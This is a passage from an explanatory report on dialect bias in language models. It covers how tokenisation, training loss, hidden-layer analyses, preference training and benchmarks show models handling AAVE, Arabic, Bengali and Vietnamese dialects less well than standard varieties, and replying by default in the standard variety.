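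The questions came from ReDial, a set of about 1,200 reasoning problems in Standard American English (SAE) that speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) rewrote in AAVE. With the text split into ordinary tokens, the models answered more of the SAE versions than the AAVE versions correctly. With the text split into single characters, that gap grew in five models and shrank in four, which is about what chance would produce.

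Yang's result is good evidence that the way a tokeniser splits a question is not the main reason for a wrong answer. The tokeniser could still have affected what the models learned, because all nine were trained on ordinary tokens. A model may have learned little about *buildin'* during pre-training because the tokeniser always split the word into fragments, and entering it letter by letter afterwards can't make up for that. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to train two models on the same text, one with ordinary tokens and one with characters.

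### Higher loss on AAVE

The *loss* on a text is the penalty −log *p* described earlier, averaged over all its tokens. With natural logarithms, its unit is the *nat*. Yang measured the loss of nine models that had only been pre-trained, and all nine had a higher loss on the AAVE version of the ReDial questions than on the Standard English version. The gap ranged from 0.47 to 0.66 nats, with a mean of about 0.56.

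A gap of 0.56 nats means that a model typically gave the actual next token about 1.75 times (*e*^0.56) as high a probability in SAE as in AAVE. For example, a probability of 20% in SAE would correspond to about 11% in AAVE.

Some of this gap may come from the choice of questions. The SAE versions are from public benchmarks, including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. These are widely copied online, so the models may have learned some of them word for word, which would lower the loss on SAE only. Loss per token is also hard to compare when the two texts have different tokens. *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms* (2026) instead divides the loss by the number of characters, in a study of dialects that include varieties of German, Italian and Arabic. Dialect text was generally harder to predict by this measure as well.

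A higher loss on a rare variety is partly unavoidable, but a model should adjust once its context includes some AAVE. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested this with more than 17,000 real tweets and six post-trained models of 14 to 70 billion parameters. Each model was given the beginning of a tweet and two continuations, one in AAVE and one in SAE. Even when the beginning was in AAVE, the SAE continuation was more predictable for all six models. The study compared four types of AAVE feature, and sentence-level grammar had the strongest effect, especially negative concord, as in *ain't nobody*.

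This extends Yang's finding to larger models and to text that people wrote spontaneously. The size of the effect is uncertain, because Gemini, Google's language model, generated the SAE versions, and text from one language model tends to be easy for another to predict. A fairer comparison would use SAE versions written by people.

### What the gradients show

During training, a program calculates how a small change in each parameter would raise or lower the loss on a text. The list of these effects is called the *gradient*, and the program uses it to adjust the parameters. The similarity score between two texts' gradients is 1 if both texts would change the parameters in the same directions and proportions, and around 0 if the changes are unrelated.

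Yang calculated gradients for the ReDial questions on the same nine pre-trained models. The gradients for an SAE question and its own AAVE version had a mean similarity of only 0.35, compared with 0.57 for pairs of unrelated SAE questions. One would expect the reverse, with two versions of the same question calling for more similar adjustments than two different questions.

Yang's conclusion that AAVE text is harder for models to learn from than unrelated SAE text is stronger than the measurements support. A gradient shows what a text would change in a model but not how hard the change is to learn. AAVE text should produce different adjustments in a model trained on little AAVE, because the model has different things to learn from it. The high similarity between unrelated SAE questions also suggests that style and format strongly affect this comparison, since all of them are exam-style questions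 and many share stock phrases.

Yang's checks with damaged SAE text support the same conclusion. Deleting 15% of the characters at random gave a similarity of 0.36, almost the same as for AAVE, and capitalising letters at random gave 0.34. Random capitals don't change what a question is about, so a low score shows that the wording or spelling is unfamiliar, which was already clear from the loss.

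### Why dialect costs more accuracy than noise

Rewriting the questions in AAVE lowered accuracy by 3.09 percentage points, while character noise and translation into other languages lowered it by between 0.04 and 1.23 points. Deleting 15% of the characters changed the gradients about as much as AAVE did and raised the loss more, but lowered accuracy much less.

Neither loss nor gradient similarity can therefore explain the errors on AAVE. Perhaps noise leaves every word in place, so a model can reconstruct the original question, while a rewrite changes the grammar that a logic or mathematics problem depends on. Models may also have seen the SAE question before and recognise it despite the noise. Testing models on new questions written in both varieties from the start would help rule out the second explanation.

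Yang concludes more broadly that the disadvantage builds up at every stage, including in the reward models used in post-training. The experiments found differences at each stage, but Yang trained no models, so could not show that differences at one stage cause those at the next, or that fixing one stage would improve the answers. Yang acknowledges this and plans controlled training experiments.

Two other limits are less serious than they look. The experiments on models' internals used fairly small open models, because companies do not publish the parameters of their best ones, but GPT-5.5, a far more capable commercial model, also lost about 3 points on the AAVE questions. Some of the dialect text came from MultiVALUE's rules, which can produce sentences that no speaker would write, but the loss, gradient and accuracy results all come from the versions by AAVE speakers.

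### English in the middle layers

Another line of research asks whether models turn other languages into English internally. If they do, they might also turn dialects into standard languages.

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each token, every layer revises a long list of numbers called the *hidden state*. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into probabilities for the next token. Researchers can apply the same conversion to the hidden state at an earlier layer to get a rough idea of the model's prediction at that point, a technique called the *logit lens*.

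In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) tracked the most likely next word at each layer of Llama-2, whose training text was about 90% English. One task was to translate the French word *fleur* into Chinese. The model produced the correct Chinese character, but in the middle layers the most likely word was *flower*. In the largest version, which has 80 layers, no language stood out in the first 40. English then led until about layer 70, and Chinese led in the last ten.

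Wendler and colleagues found that most of the hidden state in Llama-2's middle layers had little to do with any particular next word. They suggest that the model represents concepts in these layers rather than translating everything into English and back, and that the concepts lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones because the model learned mostly from English.

Tokenisation may strengthen this pull towards English. When the task was only to repeat a word, the probability of the Chinese word rose as early as that of its English equivalent, while in the other languages the English word's probability rose first. Wendler and colleagues had chosen only Chinese words that were single tokens, but just 13% of their Russian words were. They suspect that a language with its own whole-word tokens depends less on going through English.

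*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) looked at whole sentences and found that mainly nouns and verbs passed through an English stage. Small grammatical words such as French *du* mostly did not. For Mandarin, 71% of words passed through English in Gemma 2, a model trained mainly on English, and 41% in Aya 23, which was trained on 23 languages. The 2024 paper *Getting More from Less* found no English stage in Qwen1.5, a model family not centred on English.

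Researchers disagree about how much the mix of languages in the training data matters. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) interprets the evidence as showing that the internal language results from this mix. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) cites work in which models developed shared representations largely regardless of it. They could both be right, since training on several languages may generally produce a shared set of concepts, while the mix determines which language's words lie closest to them. *I play of the cello* (2026) similarly describes evidence of a bias towards English or other languages overrepresented in training.

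### Changing the hidden state

The logit lens can mislead because it shows only the part of a hidden state that maps directly to a next word. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) instead changed hidden states and observed the effect on the output. They found sentences that a model translated well in one direction but badly in another. Then they repeated the bad translation and, at one layer, replaced the hidden state at the end of the prompt with the one from the good translation. If the output switched language, the copied state must have carried information about the language, whereas if the translation improved in the same language, it must have carried content.

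As a control, they copied hidden states from unrelated sentences, which can't supply the right content. In a version of Gemma 3 with 34 layers, copying a state from a translation into English began to switch the output to English at layers 15 and 16. An unrelated English sentence worked just as well, so this was a general signal to use English. At layer 17, the matching sentence started to improve the translation, while an unrelated one made it worse. The choice of a particular language other than English mostly came at layers 22 to 24. Two other models, from the Qwen and Llama families, went through the same three stages in the same order.

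This method switched 68% to 94% of outputs to English, depending on the language pair. It worked far less well between closely related languages, switching at most 12% of outputs from Nynorsk to Swedish and 8% from Ukrainian to Russian. Information about which of two similar languages to write may be spread over several tokens or layers, so replacing a single hidden state would leave most of it in place. Qian and Scherrer warn against taking these failures as evidence that the information is missing.

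This is the best evidence so far that an English default affects what multilingual models write. But all three models are small, with at most 9 billion parameters, and had only been pre-trained.

### Do models turn dialects into standard languages?

Models don't necessarily turn Bavarian into standard German internally, or Scots into standard English. The closest direct test concerns Arabic. Chatbots often reply in Modern Standard Arabic, the shared written standard, even to messages written in a dialect. In *Does Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) Dominate Arabic Dialects in LLMs?*, Sallouh, Popovič and Färber (2026) looked for the same preference in the hidden states of five models, using matched travel sentences in Modern Standard Arabic and the dialects of 25 cities.

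Hidden states for dialect words did not lean towards the standard, as they should have if the models processed dialects through it. With 26 varieties, an even split would give each 1/26 of the total, or about 3.8%, and every variety stayed close to that share at every layer. The dialects overlapped a great deal, especially those of nearby cities such as Rabat and Fes, but they did not centre on the standard.

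The method may not be sensitive enough to show whether one variety dominates. Shani and Basirat, who devised it, had earlier applied it to separate languages and also found no dominant one, although other methods do show a pull towards English. Sallouh and colleagues also call their results exploratory because they had only 100 to 400 sentences per variety. Overlap between varieties could cause problems even if none dominates. Sallouh and colleagues cite an experiment in which separating dialects from the standard during further training improved the model's dialect writing.

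The logit lens is of little use for AAVE because AAVE and SAE share most of their words. A word such as *flower* could belong to either variety. Yang instead compared the hidden states of matched AAVE and SAE texts directly. The states differed most in the first layer, became very similar in the middle layers and moved apart again near the end. Noisy and translated texts followed much the same pattern, so it probably reflects how the layers work in general rather than special treatment of dialect.

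The models retained the difference between the two varieties. A simple classifier could identify whether the question was in SAE or AAVE at least 99% of the time from the hidden state just before the answer. This doesn't prove that the models use the information, since a hidden state can contain information that has no effect on the output.

In *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?*, Elozeiri, Abassy and colleagues (2026) studied two models built for Arabic. They first looked for neurons (individual units) that were active mainly for particular varieties. In one model, about 70% of these were in the last three of its 32 layers. Strengthening the neurons for a dialect could not make a model answer in that dialect when the question was in Modern Standard Arabic.

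Elozeiri and colleagues succeeded with a broader change. They calculated the average difference between hidden states for dialect and standard sentences, then added it to the hidden state while the model was writing. The answers shifted into the dialect, even when the question was in the standard. The models had therefore learned a good deal about writing in dialect, so their usual replies in the standard do not simply reflect a lack of knowledge. Sallouh and colleagues suggest other possible reasons, including the large share of Modern Standard Arabic in the training data, its more uniform spelling and the human preferences that shape a model in post-training.

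## How post-training shapes the variety a model prefers and writes

Post-training gives a chatbot a fairly fixed way of writing, which in English is usually standard and often American. This preference comes partly from the people and models that rate the chatbot's answers.

### How ratings change what a model writes

A reward model gives each answer a score, *r*, and a training program adjusts the reward model until its scores predict which of two answers the raters chose. The usual formula for the probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B is:

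P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

Equal scores predict an even split, and a gap of 0.4 predicts that about 60% of choices will favour A.

When developers then train the model to earn higher scores, they add a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. If β is the strength of that penalty, the ideal result multiplies the odds of writing A instead of B by e^((*r*_A − *r*_B)/β). Suppose A is in SAE and B has the same content in AAVE, the model was equally likely to write either, and raters chose A 60% of the time. With β at 0.1, the odds become e^4, or about 55 to 1, so the model writes A 98% of the time. Real training usually stops short of this ideal, but it can still make the model strongly favour a variety that raters only mildly prefer.

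Many developers now use *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model directly to make preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. DPO can exaggerate a mild preference in the same way.

### Where a preference for the standard can enter

Some raters may think that AAVE sounds rude as well as less competent than standard English. Developers rarely document who their raters are, so outsiders can't easily check whether they do. Even an unprejudiced rater has to mark down *I done it* if the instructions ask for "correct grammar".

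Ratings can also favour the standard without any rater rejecting a dialect. The two answers a rater compares usually come from a model that already writes standard English, so raters rarely get to choose AAVE. *Answering in the User's Variety* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2026) found signs of dialect in only 0.81% and 0.64% of the requests in the preference data for two open model families. The true shares may be lower, because the detection software tended to flag requests that contained no dialect.

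The example answers that models imitate at the start of post-training favour American English. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) searched 21 public post-training datasets for 1,813 pairs of American and British forms. American forms made up 76% of the 28.9 million occurrences, and 81% in the data for preferences, reward models and safety. Every dataset favoured American forms, as did all six pre-training collections the paper checked, by similar margins. Post-training data therefore mostly repeats an imbalance already present in pre-training data.

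Kou and colleagues followed ten open model families through post-training to see which stage changes a model's replies. They wrote 287 requests and used rules to produce versions in SAE, six other varieties, and informal and formal standard English. They then measured how far the replies followed the change in the request, ignoring phrases copied from it. A score of 100% means the replies to two versions differed as much as the versions themselves, and 0% means the replies did not differ.

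Before post-training, OLMo-2-7B scored 17% for British spelling. Training it to imitate example answers lowered this to 12%, and DPO then lowered it to 6%. A final round of reinforcement learning made almost no difference. For AAVE, the score was only about 2% at the start and close to zero after that first stage, so post-training had little to remove. Yet when the finished model was told to answer in AAVE, it used AAVE features at 57% of the rate in real AAVE text, compared with 1% by default.

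### Two tests of reward models

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on 1,843 requests, each with a better and a worse answer. Rule-based software converted both the requests and the answers into AAVE. The models picked the better answer 4 percentage points less often in AAVE on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In one example, a user asked for a partner's phone PIN. The reward model preferred a refusal when the text was in SAE, but an answer that gave a PIN when it was in AAVE.

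All 17 models also scored SAE answers above AAVE versions of the same answers, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. They scored the SAE answers higher even when the request was in AAVE. But on 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, mostly tweets, six models scored SAE significantly higher, nine scored AAVE significantly higher, and two showed no significant difference.

Yang tested ten other reward models on the ReDial reasoning questions, pairing the same correct answer with the SAE and AAVE versions of each question. Eight models had a significant overall preference for one dialect, but they differed on which. Averaged over all ten, answers to SAE questions scored 0.43 higher for algorithms, while answers to AAVE questions scored 0.08 higher for logic and 0.14 higher for planning. The difference for mathematics was not significant, and none of the effects exceeded a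 quarter of a standard deviation. In one pair of reward models built on the same Llama model, the one built from the version before instruction training favored SAE, and the one built from the version after it favored AAVE.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because Mire and colleagues varied the dialect of the answer and Yang varied the dialect of the question. Training compares answers to the same question, so if a reward model scores every answer to an AAVE question one point lower, the best answer still scores highest and the language model learns the same thing. The differences Yang found therefore can't by themselves teach a model to write SAE, but a preference for SAE answers over AAVE answers can.

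How the AAVE text was produced probably matters too. Mire and colleagues found a consistent preference for SAE only in text converted by rule. AAVE-speaking linguistics students rated the output of one of the two conversion tools only 3 out of 5 for naturalness, so reward models may have given the converted text lower scores partly because it was unnatural, not only because it was dialect. The tweets avoid this problem, but they are not replies to prompts, so they are a poor guide to how a reward model scores a chatbot's replies. A better test would use pairs of replies that AAVE speakers had written in both varieties.

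Yang also gave the reward models single words or fragments as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Those found only in the dialect texts, such as *wanna* and *lil*, scored higher on average than those found only in the SAE texts, such as *Calculate* and *regardless*. This is weak evidence about dialect, because *Calculate* is a strange answer to that question in any variety and the SAE list drew partly on exam questions.

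Kou and colleagues measured the preference differently, by checking which replies DPO had made more likely. After adjusting for how likely each reply was beforehand, they found that DPO favoured matching a user's British or Australian spelling over matching AAVE or Singlish (colloquial Singapore English) in all ten families. The average difference was 0.02 nats per token, or a factor of about seven over a 100-token reply.

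That is fairly good evidence that preference training treats varieties differently, but it doesn't show that prestige is the reason. British spelling changes a few letters, while AAVE and Singlish also change grammar and vocabulary. The analysis that Kou and colleagues planned in advance also gave a clear result in only two of the ten families.

### How ChatGPT answered ten varieties of English

Fleisig and colleagues conducted the best-known study of a chatbot's default variety, but it is now mainly of historical interest because they tested older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. They gave GPT-3.5 about 50 informal messages, including letters, tweets and text messages, in each of ten varieties. For each variety, they chose ten distinctive features and counted them in the messages and the replies. They also recorded how many of each had distinctively British spelling.

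| Variety | Features in messages | Features in replies | Share kept | British spelling, messages | British spelling, replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 295 | 230 | 78% | – | – |
| Standard British | 291 | 210 | 72% | 45% | 5% |
| Indian | 73 | 12 | 16% | 59% | 9% |
| Nigerian | 44 | 5.5 | 13% | 22% | 1% |
| Kenyan | 90 | 9 | 10% | 34% | 4% |
| Irish | 26 | 1 | 4% | 58% | 2% |
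| AAVE | 63 | 2 | 3% | – | – |
| Scottish | 37 | 1 | 3% | 67% | 4% |
| Singaporean | 40 | 1 | 3% | 28% | 6% |
| Jamaican | 51 | 1 | 2% | 13% | 0% |

The Scottish messages contained 37 distinctive features, and the replies contained one. The high figure for British English is misleading because most of the features GPT-3.5 kept are also normal in American English, such as the *-s* in *that helps*. Spelling distinguishes British from American English better, and British spellings mostly disappeared from the replies.

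Native speakers then rated 879 replies. Replies to the other eight varieties were rated 25% more demeaning, 15% more condescending and 9% worse at understanding the message than replies to the two standard varieties, but also about 10% more respectful. Different people rated each variety, and the messages came from different sources, so some of the gap may reflect how each group used the scale or what the messages were about.

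Asking the models to match the writer's style did not solve the problem. GPT-4's imitations showed better understanding than GPT-3.5's, but raters found them more stereotyped. One Singaporean called some exaggerated Singlish "slightly cringeworthy", while a Jamaican was "kind of impressed" by how much the model had understood.

### Whether newer models behave differently

Kou and colleagues also tested five commercial chatbots, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On the same 0% to 100% scale, none scored above 0.9% for AAVE, but they scored 9% to 21% for British spelling and 12% to 50% for Nigerian Pidgin. The default to standard English has therefore persisted through several generations of models, although it is no longer equally strong for every variety.

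Nigerian Pidgin may be an exception because researchers label it as a separate language when they collect text, which they don't do for AAVE. A model could then learn to answer Pidgin in Pidgin, as it answers French in French. This explanation is untested. Conversion rules generated the study's requests, so real users might get different results.

Models can keep writing American English even when asked for British English. Nayeem and Rafiei asked ten models for 50-word answers and used software to classify each answer as American or British from its spelling, vocabulary and phrasing. Without further instructions, 66% to 79% of the answers were classified as American. When they asked GPT-4o for British English, its American share fell from 79% to 45% on factual questions and from 77% to 35% on more conversational ones. The share for StableLM 2, a small model from a British company, fell only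 from 74% to 70% on the factual questions.

In a test on news articles, the software labelled about a tenth of the British ones American, and short answers give it less text to judge. That error rate would not explain most of the American answers from models asked for British English. But these models are older than the chatbots Kou and colleagues tested, and the newest models may follow the request better.

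*Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) found that open models adapt to the style of a conversation, often more than people do, and *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) found the same excessive adaptation in eight languages. These results seem to conflict with the findings above, but both can be true. The two studies measured things like how often a speaker uses particular words, including small grammatical words such as pronouns, and a chatbot can pick up a user's favourite words while keeping its own spelling and grammar.

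### Whether users want replies in their own variety

Answering a dialect speaker in the standard language is not necessarily a fault. A Scots speaker who asks about tax may well expect an answer in English, and a chatbot that suddenly switches to Scots could seem to be mocking them.

Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, surveyed 104 Black Americans and had 228 judge AAVE written by language models. Participants wanted to choose when a model uses AAVE. They tended to prefer standard English as the default in formal settings and were more interested in AAVE in informal ones. They rated the AAVE about as authentic as transcripts of real speech when the model had suitable instructions and examples, so quality was not the main obstacle. In another experiment, which Mire and colleagues cite, AAVE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAVE as less trustworthy and less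 suited to its role than one that used SAE.

These preferences support defaulting to the standard variety for a tax question, but not for every task. Someone who asks for help with a text message to a cousin may want it to sound like the two of them. The case against the standard is strongest when a model edits or continues a person's own words, because it then changes how that person sounds to others. In an example from *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, a tweet opened in AAVE, and five of six models preferred *I'm going to stay in my room* to *Imma stay in my room* as the continuation. The same paper cites research in which Black users found such corrections hurtful.

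Choosing a variety also requires a model that can write it. *DiaLLM* (2026) found that rewarding a model for dialect features does not reliably produce text recognisable as the intended variety, so training a model to write dialect takes more than rewarding those features.

### How AI suggestions affect people's own writing

A model's default could spread to people who accept its suggestions. In an experiment reported in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), 118 Indians and Americans wrote short texts on topics meant to bring out their cultures. Participants were randomly assigned to write with or without AI suggestions as they typed. The suggestions moved the Indians' writing towards Western styles. They also raised the Americans' productivity more than the Indians', so the Indians had to put in more effort for a similar benefit.

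Random assignment makes this good evidence that suggestions change what people write while they use them, but it does not show that the Indian participants wrote differently afterwards. The experiment was also more about Western style and cultural detail than grammar, so it is only indirect evidence that suggestions would lead a Scots or AAVE speaker to use standard forms.

People may also pick up a chatbot's habits without accepting any suggestions. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* found that people adapt to language models about as much as they adapt to each other. Someone who talks to a chatbot for an hour a day might gradually come to write more like it, but the changes people make during a conversation may not last after it ends.

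Platzgummer and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that language models could weaken standard languages. More people regard the standard as the best form of a language than use it. If models learn from what people write most often, they may reinforce common informal forms. Companies also have less reason than a nineteenth-century education ministry to make everyone write alike, and may profit from adapting a chatbot to each customer.

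So far, post-training has worked against the spread of informal usage. DPO made replies less responsive to informal writing in all ten model families that Kou and colleagues followed. The standard text that chatbots write can also end up in later models' training data, as machine-translated Wikipedia articles can. Informal usage would be more likely to spread if developers trained on users' own messages or let chatbots adapt further to each user. Evidence from Nigerian Pidgin suggests that some commercial chatbots can already adapt to users in this way.

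## How well models handle written dialects on tests

A chatbot that always replies in standard English may still answer a dialect speaker's questions correctly. Researchers check this by asking a model the same questions in a standard and a non-standard variety and comparing the scores. Most models do somewhat worse in the non-standard variety. How much worse they do depends on the dialect, the task and the model, and on how the researchers wrote the questions and scored the answers.

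### The dialect gap

The *dialect gap* is a system's score on the standard variety minus its score on matched material in a non-standard one. In *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) built the ReDial problems that Yang later used. The models they tested answered an average of 59.7% of problems correctly in SAE and 52.9% in AAVE. The absolute gap is 6.8 percentage points, or about 11% of the SAE score.

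For strong models, counting mistakes is often more useful than comparing accuracy. A model that scores 96% in SAE and 92% in AAVE has a relative gap of only about 4%, but it makes twice as many mistakes in AAVE.

Rewording a question can also turn a wrong answer into a right one. If rewording 100 questions in AAVE makes 10 right answers wrong and 4 wrong answers right, the model's accuracy falls by 6 points. A researcher who counts only the answers that became wrong will report a drop of 10 points.

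### Three ways to make matched questions

The most convincing method is to have speakers rewrite standard questions. Lin and colleagues hired 13 AAVE speakers, including people with a computing background for the programming problems. They checked each other's versions for naturalness, and people who did not speak AAVE checked that the versions kept the essential information. GPT-4o flagged possible mistakes, which people then reviewed.

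Rewriters can still change what a question means or how hard it is. For *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?*, Tran, Chau and colleagues (2026) had speakers rewrite 400 questions in six Vietnamese dialect groups. Reviewers judged that 72.1% of the 2,400 rewrites fully preserved the meaning and 6.5% did not preserve it. They rated only 58.4% as fully authentic dialect. The average gap on this test was 2.8 points, so any unfaithful rewrites left in the test could account for much of it.

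A cheaper method is to apply grammatical rules automatically. The program Multi-VALUE takes its rules from the eWAVE atlas and covers 50 varieties of English. It can turn *She is always studying* into *She always be studying* by dropping *is* and adding the AAVE habitual *be*. It applies a variety's common features more often than its rare ones, but uses the rare ones more often than speakers do to make the test harder. Researchers can convert thousands of questions this way and switch on one rule at a time.

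Grammatical rules miss much of what speakers do. An AAVE writer for ReDial changed *encode the answer* to *wrap it up*, which no such rule would produce. When Lin and colleagues used rules to add AAVE features to the SAE problems, models' scores fell as the features became denser, but never as far as on the speakers' versions. Tests built from rules may therefore understate the performance gap.

Researchers can also ask a language model to write the dialect text for a test, but the model may not be able to. *Indirect Question Answering in English, German and Bavarian* (2026) tried several models and found that most wrote "gibberish" Bavarian. EuroLLM-9B was the only free model whose Bavarian sounded natural, and the paid GPT-4o mini's did too. Gemma 2's sentences had sensible structure and logic, but the dialect was meaningless. A low score on such text would show only that a model handles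 nonsensical text poorly.

### Reasoning in AAVE

The ReDial problems come from seven public tests of programming, logic, mathematics and planning. In late 2024 Lin and colleagues tested models from the GPT, Claude, Llama, Mistral and Phi families on them. Every model scored lower in AAVE, and only Llama 3 8B's drop was small enough to be due to chance. The average gap was 5.8 points for mathematics, 6.2 for logic, 6.9 for programming and 9.0 for planning.

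GPT-4o had the largest gap, falling from 83.2% to 71.6%. Roughly 9 points of this 11.6-point gap came from the planning problems, in which a model must work out which steps can happen at the same time and how long the whole job takes. These problems are about a fifth of the test, and GPT-4o solved 78% of them in SAE and 31% in AAVE.

When Lin and colleagues told GPT-4o to think step by step, it solved 66% of the AAVE planning problems, and its overall gap shrank to 4.3 points. It could evidently understand most of these problems, but was less likely to solve them in AAVE without that instruction.

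Other mistakes came from misreading the dialect. GPT-4o treated *you gon' write a python function, python_function* as a general remark rather than an instruction to give the function that name. Double negatives such as *He don't take no breaks* also caused errors in the logic problems.

### What the 20% figure counts

In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) used Multi-VALUE to convert more than 30,000 questions into six varieties of English. The questions came from BoolQ (yes-or-no questions from Google users), SciQ (school science) and MMLU (57 subjects from accounting to religion). They tested Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini. They report that accuracy fell by up to 20%, counting only questions that a model had answered correctly in Standard American English (SAE).

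The largest loss of this kind was on MMLU in Singaporean English, where Gemma 2B missed 21.6% of the questions it had got right in SAE. Yet its overall score was 34.1% in both varieties, because it gained about as many right answers as it lost. Guessing would earn 25% on a test with four options, so many of Gemma's right answers were probably lucky, and almost any rewording would change which questions it got right.

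Over all questions, the largest drop for any model and variety was 5.6 points, for Mistral 7B on BoolQ in Singaporean English. Results for AAVE ranged from a gain of 0.1 points to a loss of 3.5. The gap is real but far smaller than 20%.

Pan and colleagues then applied single rules to see which did the most damage. They singled out three:

- *it* instead of *there*, as in *is it a difference* for *is there a difference*
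- leaving out *be* before a noun phrase, as in *Alpha emission a type of what?*
- *y'all* instead of *you*

Each of these constructions accounted for at least 45% of the loss on the questions it could change, and for 64% to 85% in AAVE, Appalachian and Southern English. Developers could therefore train models on a few constructions instead of whole dialects.

However, many questions contain none of these constructions. The *it* rule applied to only 1,629 questions and *y'all* to 1,377. Weighted by how many questions each one affects, the three rules together lower accuracy over the whole set by about 0.4 points. The full set of AAVE rules lowers it by about 1.4 points, so these three explain perhaps a quarter of the loss.

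The *y'all* result may also partly reflect how the program works, because it can replace any *you* with *y'all*, while speakers mostly use *y'all* for more than one person. Some errors are still hard to excuse. GPT-4o mini correctly answered no when asked whether *you* can drive with a beer in Texas, but wrongly answered yes when the question used *y'all*.

### Nine dialects of Bengali

In *Benchmarking Bengali Dialectal Bias*, Sami, Sumit and colleagues (2026) tested 19 open models on nine regional dialects of Bengali. They had a language model write 400 questions in standard Bengali, such as what a term means or what an object is for. Another model drafted most of the dialect versions, and native speakers corrected them all. The tested models had to answer in standard Bengali, even when the question was in a dialect.

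A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared each model's answer to a dialect question with its answer to the standard version, and scored the dialect answer out of 10. Understanding the question and getting the facts right counted for more than half of the score. People rechecked the judge's uncertain scores.

The averages ranged from 7.68 for Tangail, whose dialect is close to the standard, to 5.44 for Chittagong. Speakers of standard Bengali only partly understand Chittagong speech, according to *5-Dialects-BN* (2026). Larger models did not reliably score higher. The 20-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's gpt-oss averaged 8.70 and the 120-billion version 8.20, mainly because the larger version scored only 5.12 on Chittagong.

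These scores compare a model's answers in the dialect and the standard variety rather than measuring accuracy, so a model that answers equally badly in both can score 10. Answering in another script scores 0, which may help explain why Mistral 7B averaged only 2.26. The study also has no baseline score for two answers to the same standard question, which would differ somewhat too. Without one, it is hard to say whether the best model's score, 8.71 for Gemma 3 27B, represents a small loss or almost none. The differences between dialects are more trustworthy because the models and questions were the same throughout.

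### Distance from the standard

Earlier researchers had looked for factors that predict the gap across many languages. In 2023 Kantharuban, Vulić and Korhonen studied machine translation and speech recognition in regional dialects. They found that training data mattered, but not consistently across models or languages. In 2024 Faisal and colleagues released DialectBench, which covers 281 varieties and 10 tasks. They found many gaps, but mostly tested models that are now very old, such as multilingual BERT.

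Recent tests within single languages give clearer evidence that a dialect's distance from the standard affects how well models handle it. Tran and colleagues measured how hard each Vietnamese dialect was for a small language model to predict, then tested ten other models on reading comprehension, logical inference and recognising emotions. In the table, a factor of 2 means the small model typically gave each token about half the probability it would have had in the standard version.

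| Dialect group | Harder to predict than the standard, by a factor of | Average gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Northern | 0.9 | −0.4 |
| Southern | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| South-Central | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Thanh Hoa | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Nghe An and Ha Tinh | 2.7 | 4.7 |
| Quang Binh to Hue | 3.3 | 6.2 |

Standard written Vietnamese is close to northern speech, and models score no lower on average on the northern versions of a test than on the standard one. For other dialects, the drop in score grows almost in step with how unexpected the text is. It is largest for the dialects spoken between Quang Binh and Hue, which an average over all dialects would hide.

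A model can have a small gap between its standard and dialect scores and still do poorly on both. The Vietnamese model Vistral 7B lost only about 1.5 points on average in dialect, but it scored just 51% in standard Vietnamese. GPT-4o lost about 1 point from 78%. With only 400 questions in each variety, a 1-point difference is too small to distinguish from chance.

For *DialectalArabicMMLU*, Altakrori, Habash and colleagues (2025) had people translate 3,135 English exam questions into Modern Standard Arabic and the dialects of Egypt, Morocco, Saudi Arabia, Syria and the United Arab Emirates. Nineteen open models, all with 13 billion parameters or fewer, averaged 62.8% in English, 51.9% in Modern Standard Arabic and 47.7% in the dialects. Of the 15-point drop from English to dialect, about 11 points come from using Arabic at all and 4 from using a dialect. Most research on English dialects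 can measure only the loss from using a dialect instead of the standard language.

An Arabic dialect's distance from Modern Standard Arabic only partly predicts its score. Moroccan shares the fewest words with the standard and had the lowest score, at 45.0%. Saudi shares the most but scored 48.2%, behind both Emirati and Egyptian.

Tests of German dialects are narrower. *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect* (2026) asked models to define words from the dialect of Mainz and to give the dialect word that matched a definition. The models did badly at both, and giving them examples or rules helped only a little. Isolated words are a hard test because a sentence usually gives clues to an unfamiliar word, so a model that fails this test might still understand most of a message in the dialect. Many other German dialects are untested, and Platzgummer and colleagues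 link this to the dialects' lack of a language code.

### When a translation has several correct spellings

Most of these tests use questions with a fixed answer, which are much easier to mark than translations into a dialect. The usual score for translation, BLEU, uses the proportion of a translation's single words, and of its runs of two, three and four words, that also occur in a reference translation. It multiplies these four proportions together, takes the fourth root and lowers the result if the translation is too short.

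In the earlier Scots example, the reference was *I dinnae ken whaur she's gaun* and a model wrote *I dinna ken whar she's gaun*. Four of the six words match, but only one of the five pairs of adjacent words does. Every run of three or four words contains *dinna* or *whar*, so none match. Two of the four proportions are therefore zero, which makes the score zero for a good translation. Researchers usually calculate BLEU over many sentences, which avoids zeros, but spelling differences still lower the score.

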